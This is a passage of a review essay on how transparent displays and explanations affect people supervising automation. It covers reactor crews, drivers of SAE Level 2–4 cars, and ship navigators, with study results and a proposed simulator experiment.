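(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.97.

If the sensor disagrees, the chance falls to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39.

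These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a useful explanation could look like. The system could name one reading for the crew to check and the value they should find if the diagnosis is right, instead of describing the model's reasoning. Crews already do something similar when they compare the plant's response with the expected response in a procedure.

According to slides hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on experiments with computerised procedures, crews risk "shadowing" the procedure, following closely behind it. The slides cite a 2014 study that found a higher workload for shift supervisors, particularly from the confirmations the procedures required. A system that asks for confirmation at every step could therefore use up the supervisor's attention on steps that are fine.

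Checking also depends on how a plant trains its crews. The same slides describe a problem with false positives that appeared in one study but not in a follow-up at a plant's training simulator. The crew in the follow-up checked everything, which the slides attribute to a working style that the plant had written down and practised. Better displays might make this checking faster, but they may do little for a crew that has never learned to check.

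Regulators would need to decide what evidence is enough to accept an automated system. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues asked whether a regulator would accept a technology that its operators do not understand, and whether blind trust could ever count as validation. They found no guidance to help designers decide whether to show or hide a system's workings.

Halden has since turned to automation failures. Skraaning's 2024 presentation describes a programme running to 2026 that uses a simulator of a small modular reactor, a compact reactor that may share a control room with several others. The researchers want to study "systemic" failures, in which the automation may work as designed but receives bad data, conflicts with another automatic system or operates outside the conditions it was built for. They plan to then identify and test ways to help operators cope.

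These experiments come closer than the 2020 procedure study to the situation Wickens and colleagues wanted to see, because the automation contributes to the problem. But they use the simulator's built-in automation and displays, so they start from how people handle failures rather than how best to explain an AI diagnosis.

They also test operators individually. IFE's *Control Room and Interaction Design* describes a small laboratory for this purpose alongside the full-scope simulators, one of which can represent up to 12 small reactors. Individual tests need fewer licensed operators, so researchers can run more of them and detect smaller effects. But in a full crew, one operator can question a diagnosis while another watches the plant and the supervisor keeps track of the procedure. A display that overloads one person might be manageable for three, but it might also lead all three to look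 at the same screen, which only a test with a whole crew could reveal.

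## Drivers who must watch both the car and the road

In a reactor crew, one operator can read the automation's display while another watches the plant, but a driver has to watch both the display and the road. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels 50 metres during a 1.5-second glance at the dashboard. Whether an explanation is worth that glance depends on how much of the driving is still the person's job.

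### Supervisors, standby drivers and passengers

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, sorts driving automation into levels. These are unrelated to the levels of situation awareness or of the SAT model. From Level 2 upwards, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time.

| SAE level | Role | What the person has to do | What an explanation could help with |
|---|---|---|---|
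| 2 | Supervisor | Watch the road throughout and correct the car | Noticing that the car has made a mistake |
| 3 | Standby driver | Take over when the car requests it | Knowing what to look for on taking over |
| 4 and 5 | Passenger | Nothing, at Level 4 only within a limited area | Feeling informed and at ease |

A supervisor stops watching the road while reading a display. A standby driver can read safely while the car drives, but has only seconds to respond once a takeover request sounds. A passenger has no driving task and is free to read. A display that passengers like could therefore be dangerous for a supervisor, and a study's results apply mainly to the role its participants had.

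### Driving assessors who looked for a reason

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how experts would handle a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. In November 2024, eight professional driving assessors, who train examiners of learner drivers, rode through real traffic jams in the Netherlands.

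A hired driver in the front did all the driving, but the car appeared to drive itself, a setup researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz study. Each assessor sat in the back, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the live view ahead. A tablet turned blue when the "automation" was active, orange for a non-urgent takeover request and red for an urgent one. Both requests came with a sound. The colours loosely followed those of two commercial Level 3 systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. The assessors took over by pressing two buttons on the dummy wheel.

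In sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the drivers received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without a request, for instance because the car was leaving a large gap and holding up other traffic.

The assessors often looked for the cause of a request to take over and could not find it. One was surprised by a request when little was happening, and wondered whether the car had reacted to a motorcyclist. Another saw the red screen, looked for a cause and asked what they were doing wrong. This search came at a bad time, because the assessors also wanted to check their mirrors and the space around the car before taking over.

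Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that the reason for a takeover request affects what the driver should do next. The driver has to find the hazard if there is one, but can resume ordinary driving if the car has merely reached the end of the stretch where it can drive itself. Orange and red screens show how urgent the request is but not the reason for it. One or two words, such as "tunnel" or "obstacle ahead", could give the reason.

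The study shows that experts wanted reasons, but it could not test whether reasons would have helped them, because the tablet never gave any. The experimenters also sent some requests at random to imitate unexpected system events, so the assessors were sometimes looking for a cause that did not exist. In a real car, each request would have a cause, though it might be something the driver cannot see, such as a failing sensor.

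The evidence that this wish was widespread is also fairly weak. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to find themes in the transcripts, and then checked the quotations against the recordings. When they gave the same prompt to three other models, two also identified a need for transparency or for reasons, but the third did not list it as a theme.

Although the assessors were in the role of standby drivers, most behaved like supervisors and kept watching the road. One attributed this to professional habit. Thinking aloud and their instructions may also have kept them alert. According to the published paper, the researchers told them they did not have to watch the road. But in a preprint of the same paper, Bazilinskyy and colleagues described the assessors' primary task as monitoring the system and taking over whenever they felt it necessary. If the assessors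 understood their task that way, their vigilance is weak evidence of how people behave at Level 3.

The missing reasons are more concerning because these drivers were experienced professionals who were already watching the traffic, and they still could not always tell why the car signalled them to take over. A driver looking up from a video would have even less information for working out the reason.

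### Which mode is the car in?

A car may offer several levels of automation during one trip, so drivers also have to know their current role. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied this with 16 drivers on a public highway in Gothenburg. Unlike the Dutch assessors, they sat in the real driver's seat. They drove the car in manual mode and supervised a working Level 2 system. For Level 3, a hidden driver in the back seat took control.

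The drive lasted about 45 minutes, with a short stop halfway to change the dashboard display. The researchers had explained both systems beforehand, much as a dealer might when handing over a new car, but drivers still made mistakes:

| What the researchers saw | Drivers (of 16) | Occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel, or hovering near it, at Level 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Hands on the wheel at Level 3, where this was unnecessary | 3 | 12 |
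| Switching off Level 2 by accident | 3 | 6 |
| Uncertainty about the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Not all of this is mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about which mode the car is in. Some drivers may have taken their hands off the wheel at Level 2 to test the system, or out of habit from Level 3. Holding the wheel at Level 3 is harmless and may only show that a driver does not trust the car yet.

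Uncertainty after a takeover request is more dangerous. Two of the three drivers who experienced this uncertainty had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but the car went to manual mode. A driver who makes this mistake believes that the car is steering when nobody is. Explaining the reason for the request would not correct this mistake, because a driver can know that traffic is merging ahead and still be wrong about who is steering. The driver needs to see the car's current state, which is the simplest part of transparency.

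The dashboard display may affect how often drivers take their hands off the wheel. During Level 2, one display showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel, and the other showed only a small icon. Kim and colleagues counted four occasions of hands-off driving with the picture and seven with the icon, and think the picture may have helped. But only five drivers accounted for all 11 occasions, and the researchers had not set out to compare the displays.

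Kim and colleagues doubt that a better display alone could solve the problem. In a 2020 road study they discuss, drivers often noticed from the change in speed, rather than from the display, that cruise control had switched on or off. Some missed an accidental deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual signal. Kim and colleagues recommend that cars change modes consistently and as drivers expect. If a car always returned to manual mode after a takeover request, and drivers learned this before their first trip, the dashboard would have less to convey when they had to take over. All three cases of uncertainty came at the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that people can learn such a rule quickly.

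The study provides little evidence about explanations themselves, because neither display was meant to test them. It also recorded mistakes but not their consequences. The drivers had agreed not to use the brake or steering wheel to override Level 3, and researchers sat beside and behind them throughout.

### A display for passengers

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) reports the on-road experiment that tested explanations most directly, though its participants were passengers. The experiment used mixed reality, which overlays computer graphics on a person's view, to show passengers how the car's software interpreted the road. It compared graphics that showed what the software perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. It also compared graphics that were always on with graphics that appeared only in risky situations.

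Graphics showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even when they did not explain why the car behaved as it did. A driver supervising the car could make better use of such graphics than a passenger, because a driver who notices that the car has not marked a cyclist can brake.

It is unclear whether supervisors would notice the missing mark. Kim, Yeo and colleagues designed their explanations for people who take no part in the driving, so their participants could look at the graphics for as long as they liked. The marks might work for supervisors if they appear on the road itself, as they did in this experiment, because the driver would not have to look down. But bright outlines around every detected car could draw attention away from a car the system has not detected.

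The researchers also suggest using the estimated risk of the traffic situation to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed. For a supervisor with an ordinary dashboard screen, risky situations could be the wrong time to show one. A passenger wants to know why the car is braking hard, but a supervisor would have to look away from the hazard to read the reason. If the screen changes four times a minute and each change takes 1.5 seconds to read, a driver who reads everything looks away from the road for six seconds a minute, or 10 per cent of the time. Showing explanations only in risky situations would reduce that total, but the remaining glances would all come when the driver most needs to watch the road.

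### Lights that point to the hazard

A car can direct the driver's eyes towards a hazard instead of describing it on the dashboard. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) tested this in a simulator with 37 drivers aged 20 to 64. The drivers supervised a system that drove in slow motorway traffic at up to 50 kilometres an hour. They were responsible for safety throughout, as at Level 2, but could read news or choose music on a tablet when they thought the traffic allowed it.

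The researchers compared three ways of alerting the driver. The first used only sounds. The second added an icon behind the steering wheel that showed what the system had detected or why it needed attention. The third replaced the icon with strips of light around the windscreen and side windows, which lit up on the side where the driver should look. The lights were yellow when the driver only had to pay attention. When the driver had to take over, the lights were red and the seat vibrated.

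One test compared the icon and the lights, without any sound, as the car approached a point where two motorways merged. Drivers noticed the icon on nine of 22 occasions (41 per cent) and the lights on 19 of 23 (83 per cent), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). A driver looking at a tablet or out of the window can easily miss an icon behind the wheel, but can still see a light at the edge of the windscreen in peripheral vision. The test measured only whether drivers noticed the alert, not whether they then dealt with the merging traffic any better.

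The lights did not help when drivers had to step in. The researchers staged two emergencies, one in which the car ahead braked hard and one in which another car cut in. They also staged a situation in which the system could no longer drive because the vehicle it was following had left the lane.

| | Sound only | Sound and icon | Sound, lights and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the two emergencies | 7 of 48 (15%) | 6 of 47 (13%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
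| Took back control after losing the vehicle ahead | 9 of 23 (39%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Average time to do so | 4.3 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the higher crash rate with the lights may be due to chance. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of signals made situations seem more dangerous than they were. Five participants reported being frightened, and 21 found something unpleasant about how this version attracted attention. The vibration always came with the red lights, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

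In the last two rows, drivers given more information took back control more often but needed longer to do it. The researchers suggest that the extra signals took time to interpret but helped people understand that they had to act. This resembles the trade-off between reading and deciding that has been studied in laboratories. The pattern is plausible, but the samples were too small to confirm it.

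These results suggest using different signals for different jobs. A yellow light can show a supervising driver where to look without drawing their eyes off the road. In an emergency, adding other signals to a clear warning sound may not help. The lights also gave no reason for the alert, and drivers often did not understand what was happening at complicated moments. When the speed of traffic kept crossing the system's limit of 50 kilometres an hour, only 39 per cent of drivers understood the situation when they had the lights, and 16 per cent when they had the icon.

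### Spoken explanations and slower steering

Spoken messages don't compete for a driver's eyes, but they take time to hear. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) measured how drivers responded to spoken messages of different lengths. In a moving simulator, 39 drivers aged 19 to 30 each completed three drives in a Level 3 car. The car drove itself for part of each trip, and the participant drove the rest. A voice announced each event eight seconds in advance.

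While the car was driving itself, the voice always gave a full explanation, for example that there was a slow car ahead and that the participant's car would change lanes to pass it. While the participant was driving, the message depended on the version of the voice. The full message included both what was ahead and its consequence, for example that there were obstacles ahead and that the lane would be blocked in 600 feet. The shorter versions mentioned only the obstacles or only the blocked lane.

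| | What is ahead and what it will lead to | Only what is ahead | Only what it will lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to start steering | 6.15 seconds | 4.89 seconds | 4.67 seconds |
| Average time to start braking | 5.18 seconds | 4.93 seconds | 4.39 seconds |
| Drivers who ranked it first | 21 | 14 | 4 |
| Drivers who ranked it last | 3 | 11 | 25 |

Drivers started steering about a second and a half later with the full message than with the forecast alone. At 90 kilometres an hour, a car covers 37 metres in that time. This was the only significant difference in response times. The differences in braking could be due to chance. The difference in steering between the full message and the one that named only the obstacle narrowly missed Wang's threshold for significance.

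Most drivers nevertheless preferred the full message. They trusted it more in individual situations and found it more satisfying, often because it told them about things they could not see. A designer relying on these ratings would choose the version with the slowest steering, just as trust ratings favored a worse display in the convoy experiment.

The length of the message may explain part of the delay. At 150 words a minute, the full example takes about six seconds to speak, while naming only the obstacles takes about two and a half. Drivers who heard the full message began to steer after 6.15 seconds on average, so many of them may have waited for it to end. They had heard enough to start much earlier, because the full message opened with the same words as the shorter one about obstacles. A pause after those words might have encouraged them to steer sooner.

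Responding later does not always make driving worse. No one crashed, and the drivers' speed and lane-keeping did not differ significantly between the messages. With eight seconds' notice, a driver has time to listen and then steer smoothly. In an emergency with three seconds' notice, the same message would still be playing when the car reached the obstacle.

The experiment cannot show whether a shorter explanation would have helped a supervisor or a standby driver, because the messages differed only while people were driving themselves. When the car drove, everyone heard the same explanation. Drivers took about 7.4 seconds to take over at the car's request with every version, as one would expect if the versions did not yet differ.

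Drivers rated the full explanation as more helpful to their goals, and trusted it more, when the car was driving than when they were. People can listen to a forecast when they don't have to steer, but may not need all of it when they do. Some of Wang's participants complained about unnecessary information even in the version they preferred.

Drivers who heard only the forecast that their lane would be blocked reported being surprised or confused, and began looking around for the cause, much like the Dutch assessors. Naming the obstacle without the forecast may be the best compromise, since drivers responded almost as fast and far fewer disliked it. Wang also describes a 2023 simulator study by Zang in which an intermediate amount of information led to better awareness and lower workload than less or more information did.

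In an earlier experiment with 24 drivers, Wang found that a voice from a small robot caused more visual distraction than a voice without a body, so speech frees drivers' eyes for the road only if its source gives them nothing to look at.

### When the car misreads the road

An explanation can also reveal a car's mistakes in detecting what is in front of it. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied how people react to this. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 participants rode as passengers in a Level 4 car that explained its actions aloud. Some explanations specified the vehicles and people the car was responding to. Others were too vague to reveal any detection mistakes.

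The mistakes were misclassifications, such as taking a van for a bus. Vague explanations did not make passengers feel any safer than specific ones that revealed a few errors. The researchers had expected them to, because vague explanations would never contradict what passengers could see. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed errors.

For a passenger who cannot intervene, this anxiety has no benefit, at least when the mistake does not affect how the car drives. Omeiza and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer or a remote operator may need details that a passenger does not. A driver supervising a Level 2 car is more like the remote operator. If the car announces that it is slowing for "traffic", the driver cannot check the claim. If it announces a bus and the driver sees a van, the driver learns that the car can misidentify vehicles, and may watch it more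 closely at the next junction.

That extra caution is useful only if drivers can tell which mistakes matter. Mislabelling a van as a bus is harmless if the car still brakes for it, but a car that mistakes a stationary lorry for a road sign may not brake at all. Suppose the car makes 20 harmless labelling errors for every dangerous one. A driver who took over each time would make 20 needless interventions for every necessary one, some of them risky in themselves, and would probably soon start ignoring the car's announcements. The car also cannot announce an object it has missed completely, so the driver would have to notice that an announcement was missing.

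Participants could not take control and did not need a driving licence. The experiment therefore shows that honest detail can make people uncomfortable, but it does not show whether the discomfort would make them safer supervisors. For that, the discomfort would have to make drivers look at the road more, and at the right part of it.

### Before, during and after a takeover

For a standby driver, the timing of an explanation may matter as much as its content. A car can often give the reason for a takeover well before the driver has to act, because many limits of the automation are known in advance.

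The international rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems encourage this kind of planning. UN Regulation 157, which applies in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties, restricts these systems to certain roads, such as those with controlled access and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. It originally limited them to 60 kilometres an hour. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130, but only for cars that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to safety if the driver does not take over.

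The regulation requires each manufacturer to state the conditions its system can handle. It does not ban automated driving at night, in rain or in tunnels, according to the preprint by Bazilinskyy and colleagues. Outside the stated conditions, the car must request a takeover, perform a minimum risk manoeuvre or do both. A car that cannot drive itself in tunnels can therefore give the driver a reason for a takeover as soon as its map shows a tunnel ahead.

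How early that can be depends on the car's speed. The table assumes a constant speed, a tunnel that the map shows one kilometre ahead, and an unexpected obstacle that the sensors detect at 150 metres. Both distances are illustrative.

| Reason for the request | Notice at 60 km/h | Notice at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel 1 kilometre ahead | 60 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Obstacle 150 metres ahead | 9 seconds | 4 seconds |

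Even at the higher speed, the driver has time to hear about the tunnel, put down a phone and look around. The 28 seconds available are close to the 27 that people often need to recover from a secondary task, according to the review that Saghafian and colleagues cite. The driver has no time to hear a sentence about the obstacle at 130 kilometres an hour, and little time at 60.

A two-stage request uses this difference. In the Dutch study, the car's first request before a tunnel was orange, and it turned red only if the assessor had not yet taken over. Across the whole study, only four of the 54 orange requests turned red. The orange stage could give the reason, and the red stage could simply tell the driver to take the wheel. But the assessors were alert professionals, and nobody compared their two-stage requests with single ones. Liang and colleagues also warn that drivers may dismiss an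 early request as a false alarm if they cannot yet see the reason for it. Naming the tunnel and giving its distance should make this less likely.

During the takeover, a driver has to look at the road, find the controls and be sure that the car has handed over. The evidence supports very short messages at this point, perhaps a single word naming the hazard or a light on the side where it is. The display should also make it obvious that the car is in manual mode, since the drivers in Gothenburg got this wrong.

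The car could give a fuller reason after the takeover, too late to help with it but in time to end a pointless search. The assessor who suspected that the car had reacted to a motorcyclist might otherwise have kept looking for one. Explanations afterwards could also keep drivers from repeating mistakes. In the Gothenburg study, drivers tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable, and the car did not explain why it was unavailable. Some drivers repeatedly switched off Level 2 by accident. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson suggest that the car should give the reason when a driver repeats an error.

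A message given afterwards should probably wait until the next stop. According to a 2024 road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, drivers need at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watch the road ahead as much as in normal driving. A message during that time could interrupt their recovery, while one at a stop would take no attention away from driving. The driver might have forgotten the details by then, so the car would have to identify the event clearly, for instance with a short replay.

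The seven experts Wang interviewed, from AI, social science and human-computer interaction, also described explanation as a process in which people learn from earlier events. They recommended training for drivers alongside better displays. But they saw a legal risk in explaining more. If a car tells its driver why it needs help, the manufacturer might argue after a crash that the driver understood the situation and was therefore to blame, even if the driver had only a few seconds to listen.

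## Why transparency is hard to build and measure in realistic tasks

The studies of navigators, reactor crews and drivers tested very different forms of transparency. Navigators saw a planned track with labels on nearby ships, reactor crews saw a panel showing the progress of an automatic start-up, and drivers heard a voice warning of obstacles. If their results differ, the cause may be the job or the time available, but it may also be the form of transparency tested.

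### The same level, different displays

The SAT model was meant to give designers a common set of transparency levels. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara (2017) examined how researchers had built such levels in the five studies then available. Mercado, Selkowitz and Stowers had each led one, and Wright two. Only three of the five used the SAT model, so Bhaskara sorted all the displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency.

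At the medium level, all five studies added the agent's reasoning. In Wright's convoy study this was a short phrase, such as "Activity in area: Dense Fog". Mercado's participants got a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic, with wedges for speed, coverage and other factors. At the next level, the studies added different kinds of information:

| Study | What "high" transparency added | Result compared with "medium" |
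|---|---|---|
| Mercado, unmanned vehicles | Uncertainty about the recommendation | People rejected 81% of wrong advice instead of 67% |
| Selkowitz, robot in a squad | Predicted effect on the robot's resources | People understood the robot's reasoning better |
| Stowers, unmanned vehicles | Predicted success of each plan | Higher usability ratings, significance not reported |
| Wright, convoy | Age of the report behind the advice | People accepted more wrong advice |
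| Wright, routes for soldiers | Predicted use of resources on each route | People used more fuel |

The evidence here conflicts on whether high transparency is better than medium, and even on the narrower question of whether to show uncertainty. Showing uncertainty helped Mercado's participants catch errors, but when Selkowitz added it to the predictions, scores for situation awareness were no longer significantly better than with any other display. Mercado used faded graphics and a written sentence to show uncertainty, while Selkowitz used half-transparent blocks, so the way uncertainty is drawn could matter as much as the information itself.

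In a 2020 report for Idaho National Laboratory, Skraaning and colleagues audited a partly overlapping set of studies and found inconsistencies even within single displays. Designers had assigned an item to one level of the SAT model but shown it at another, or at two levels at once. Displays from the laboratory that developed the model were also inconsistent with each other. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that researchers had not shown that the displays expressed the model faithfully (verification) or that the model predicted how people would perform (validation).

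They called the evidence "fickle". Task performance and trust only sometimes improved from one level of transparency to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to parts of the questionnaire. They described the situation awareness effects in Selkowitz's study as small but reported effect sizes of 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large on the usual scale. If they meant 0.06 to 0.07, the effects were moderate by the usual convention, so this part of the evidence may be slightly better than they suggested.

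Bhaskara reports that Chen and colleagues, who created the SAT model, suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only two of the model's three levels, the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. This is the model's most relevant idea for a driver or navigator with little time, but nobody had tested it by 2017. The cumulative experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022 could not test it either.

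A standard could make displays easier to compare. In 2020, a working group of the IEEE, an engineering association, was drafting one with measurable levels of transparency for five groups, including users, accident investigators and the public. An assessor could use such levels to check whether a system discloses certain information, but a display could meet the highest level and still take too long to read. Designs also keep changing. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, a paper from April 2026, applies contrastive explanations to supervised ships. These explanations compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, which a planned track or a list of detected ships does not do.

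### What the display is compared with

Skraaning and colleagues also criticised the SAT studies for lacking a baseline condition, in which people work without the information being tested. Without a baseline, an experiment can show that one transparent display is better than another, but not that either is better than a display that leaves the information out.

In an experiment, Gegoff and colleagues randomly assigned 142 students to three versions of a task in which they chose between two uninhabited vehicles. The low-transparency version gave basic facts about the vehicles and the mission, including the percentage weight of each criterion. The medium-transparency version also used row size to show these weights and added a graph of the scores the system had calculated for each vehicle. The high-transparency version also showed how the system had calculated those scores.

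| | No extra information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students decided faster with the high version than with the medium one, but students with no extra information were fastest. The abstract's statement that more information led to faster decisions is therefore true only when comparing the high and medium versions. Gegoff and colleagues think the symbols in the high version made the graph easier to understand. The medium version gave students scores but left them to work out where the scores came from.

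This affects how to interpret other experiments with the same task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people decided faster with high transparency than with low, but its low-transparency display already contained some information about the system's reasoning. That display may itself have slowed people down, which would account for part of the difference.

In the 2025 experiment, students with extra information also had to judge after each mission whether it was accurate, and they probably checked it while choosing a vehicle. Students without extra information had nothing to check, so some of the difference in decision time may come from this additional task rather than from reading the display.

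### Separating information from advice

Experiments on transparency usually give people a recommendation and vary how much they are told about it, so better results may only mean that people follow good advice more readily. Gegoff and colleagues separated the information from the advice by having each student complete 60 missions in which the system recommended a vehicle and 60 in which it did not, with the same amount of extra information throughout. The recommendation was right on 82.5 per cent of missions.

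Students who had both a recommendation and extra information chose correctly on 91 per cent of missions, significantly more often than those who had the recommendation alone (*p* = 0.01). Without a recommendation, students with extra information chose correctly on 86 per cent of missions, not significantly more often than those without it. The researchers had expected extra information to help more when there was no recommendation, because students would have to think for themselves.

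Information had a significant benefit when combined with advice but not without it. The difference between these two effects was not significant (*p* = 0.28), so the benefit could be the same in both cases and the gap due to chance. The experiment therefore does not establish that information works only in combination with advice.

Students seemed to look at the information more carefully when they had no recommendation. They judged its accuracy correctly 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one, a statistically significant difference but too small to matter much in practice. In the missions without a recommendation, extra information also raised workload. A recommendation may have made the information easier to use by giving students a single claim to check, so that they didn't have to compare both vehicles from scratch.

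Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations describing a situation affected participants more positively than explanations prescribing what to do. This is compatible with the later result, because a description can accompany a recommendation or replace it. It is also another reason to treat descriptions and recommendations separately when designing a display.

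The distinction is harder to draw when a system acts on its own. A ship that steers itself begins a turn without recommending it first, and the navigator has to decide whether to stop it. Gegoff and colleagues studied automation that makes proposals, and they point out that supervisors may need other kinds of transparency, such as a clear signal when the automation changes mode. The students in their experiment also had up to 60 seconds for each mission and learned immediately afterwards whether they had been right, whereas a navigator may never find out whether a turn was the best one.

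### What researchers gain and lose with realism

Ecological validity is how closely the people, tasks, displays and pressures in a study match those of real work. Researchers usually have less control over what happens in studies with higher ecological validity. The table compares five types of study.

| Type of study | Control and sample | Rare failures | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at a computer | Tight control, often more than 100 people | Easy to stage, but so frequent that people expect them | A smaller bonus |
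| Navigators shown still traffic pictures | Tight control, a few dozen experts | Easy to stage, but nothing gets worse while the navigator thinks | None |
| Crews in a full-scope simulator | Less control, few crews | Researchers can stage dangerous ones in context | Professional pride, but no physical danger |
| Drivers on the road with a hidden driver | Little control over traffic, only 8 and 16 people in the Dutch and Gothenburg studies | Too dangerous to stage | Real traffic, but someone else keeps the car safe |
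| Observation of real work | No control, usually few people | Appear by chance, if at all | Real |

Still pictures let researchers show every navigator the same traffic, so any difference between displays is easy to trace. But the traffic in a picture stays still however long a navigator takes to understand it. At sea, two ships closing at 30 knots would be a third of a nautical mile nearer to each other after 40 seconds.

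A simulator can restore time pressure and competing tasks, but using one does not guarantee that researchers measure performance. In the full-mission simulator study in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, navigators tried a mock-up that suggested routes, and the researchers then asked them how trustworthy and interpretable it was. Aylward (2022) similarly gathered the views of 19 Swedish navigators on a commercial collision-avoidance aid, using three traffic scenarios. Such opinions can reveal what is missing from a display, but they cannot show whether it helps navigators stop a bad turn.

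Researchers can study drivers in real traffic, but they cannot ethically stage the failure they most want to study. If they observe ordinary work instead, they have to wait for the failure to happen. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, a researcher who watches it for 40 hours a week will wait 25 weeks, on average, to see one.

Researchers can stage only the failures they have thought of. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that rare events arising from several interacting factors are particularly hard to assess. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the failed sensor and the alerts that came with it. Feary and Roth call for better ways to describe the environment in which people will use a new system, which would help researchers choose failures worth staging.

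### Fieldwork is not a field test

Several designers of transparent displays began by studying real work. For *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe first observed navigators at work, then held design workshops, and then ran a controlled experiment. Linköping University describes a similar sequence for its project, which starts with field studies, accident reports and interviews and moves on to prototypes that users try out.

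Fieldwork makes it more likely that a display contains what navigators need. It does not show that the display works at sea, because nobody in the fieldwork was using it. The navigators van de Merwe observed were avoiding collisions themselves, and a person supervising a system that does this may need different information, such as which ships the system has detected.

In a field test, researchers would install the finished display on the bridge of a working ship. They could start safely by letting the system plan manoeuvres without steering. The navigator would judge each plan on the display and then steer as usual, and the researchers would compare those judgements with what happened. This would test the display in real traffic and weather, but it would not show whether the navigator would take control from a system that was already turning the ship.

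### What the measures miss

Researchers often test situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking questions. Selkowitz, the only one of Bhaskara's five studies that measured awareness, did this when the robot met an obstacle. This method is a better test of what people know than asking them how aware they feel. But during the pause, a person can spend a minute working out an answer that would have come too late if the situation had continued. People can also learn from the questions what to look for next time.

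Questionnaires avoid the pause, but according to van de Merwe and colleagues, a common rating scale for situation awareness may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Their review also shows that Skraaning and Jamieson used this scale in their first two reactor experiments but a different measure in the third, where a program ran the plant. This makes the awareness results hard to compare between the two kinds of automation.

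Timing only how quickly a person understands, or only how quickly they act, does not show whether they made a good decision in the time available. In the experiment with 34 navigators, the researchers timed how long understanding took, but a navigator may understand a bad plan and still hesitate to stop it. Takeover experiments time the first action, which a driver may take before understanding anything.

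Self-reported workload can also miss distraction. In the third reactor experiment, operators reported the same workload with and without the dedicated displays, yet they noticed fewer deviations in the plant when using the displays. A workload questionnaire measures how hard the work felt to operators, not where they were looking. Someone absorbed in a clear, well-designed panel may feel comfortable while missing a value that is drifting on another screen.

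Eye tracking can show where people look but not why. One experiment in the 2022 review found that each look at the display lasted longer when it showed more information, while another found no difference. Longer looks could mean that people were learning something useful or struggling to understand the display. Researchers need to know what else was on the screen or outside the window during those looks, and whether the person missed it.

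Small samples of experts add uncertainty to all these measures. Suppose a better display raises the share of navigators who stop a wrong turn from 50 to 80 per cent, a very large improvement. If ten navigators use each display and each faces one wrong turn, a standard test has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. About 40 navigators per display would raise that chance to 80 per cent. With only ten, the observed difference would have to be at least 40 percentage points to count as significant, so a significant result would exaggerate the true difference of 30 points.

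### A study that could separate the two views

A simulator study of ship supervision could test whether showing navigators the system's reasoning helps or hinders them. Each navigator would supervise a ship that steers itself, with a view from the bridge, radio calls to answer and a log to keep. They would also need a simple way to take control. In his 2023 talk, van de Merwe pointed out that transparency has little effect if people have no means of control.

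The baseline display would be ordinary bridge instruments, which show other ships and the ship's own heading but not the system's plans. A second display would add the planned track and a mark on every ship the system has detected. A third would also explain the system's actions by showing which ship it is responding to, how it has classified the encounter and which ship should give way. The system would steer in the same way in every condition, so no group would receive extra advice.

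**Deadline.** Another ship comes into view straight ahead and does not turn. Both ships travel at 15 knots. If they must pass at least half a nautical mile apart, and the widest turn a navigator can reasonably make is 60 degrees, the last distance at which turning still works is

*R* = 0.5 / sin(30°) = 1 nautical mile.

The ships close at half a nautical mile a minute. If the other ship appears at 4 nautical miles, the navigator has six minutes before the ships are 1 nautical mile apart, or 90 seconds if it appears at 1.75. The researchers would subtract the time the simulated ship takes to respond to its rudder from both figures.

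In some encounters, the system would fail to detect the other ship, and in others it would detect the ship but wrongly conclude that the other ship must give way. A missing mark would reveal the first error and a stated reason would make the second easier to spot, so neither display would have an unfair advantage. Each navigator would use each display for a day. The system would fail in two of each day's 20 encounters, once at each deadline. Some of its correct manoeuvres should look odd but be safe, to identify navigators who intervene whenever they are surprised.

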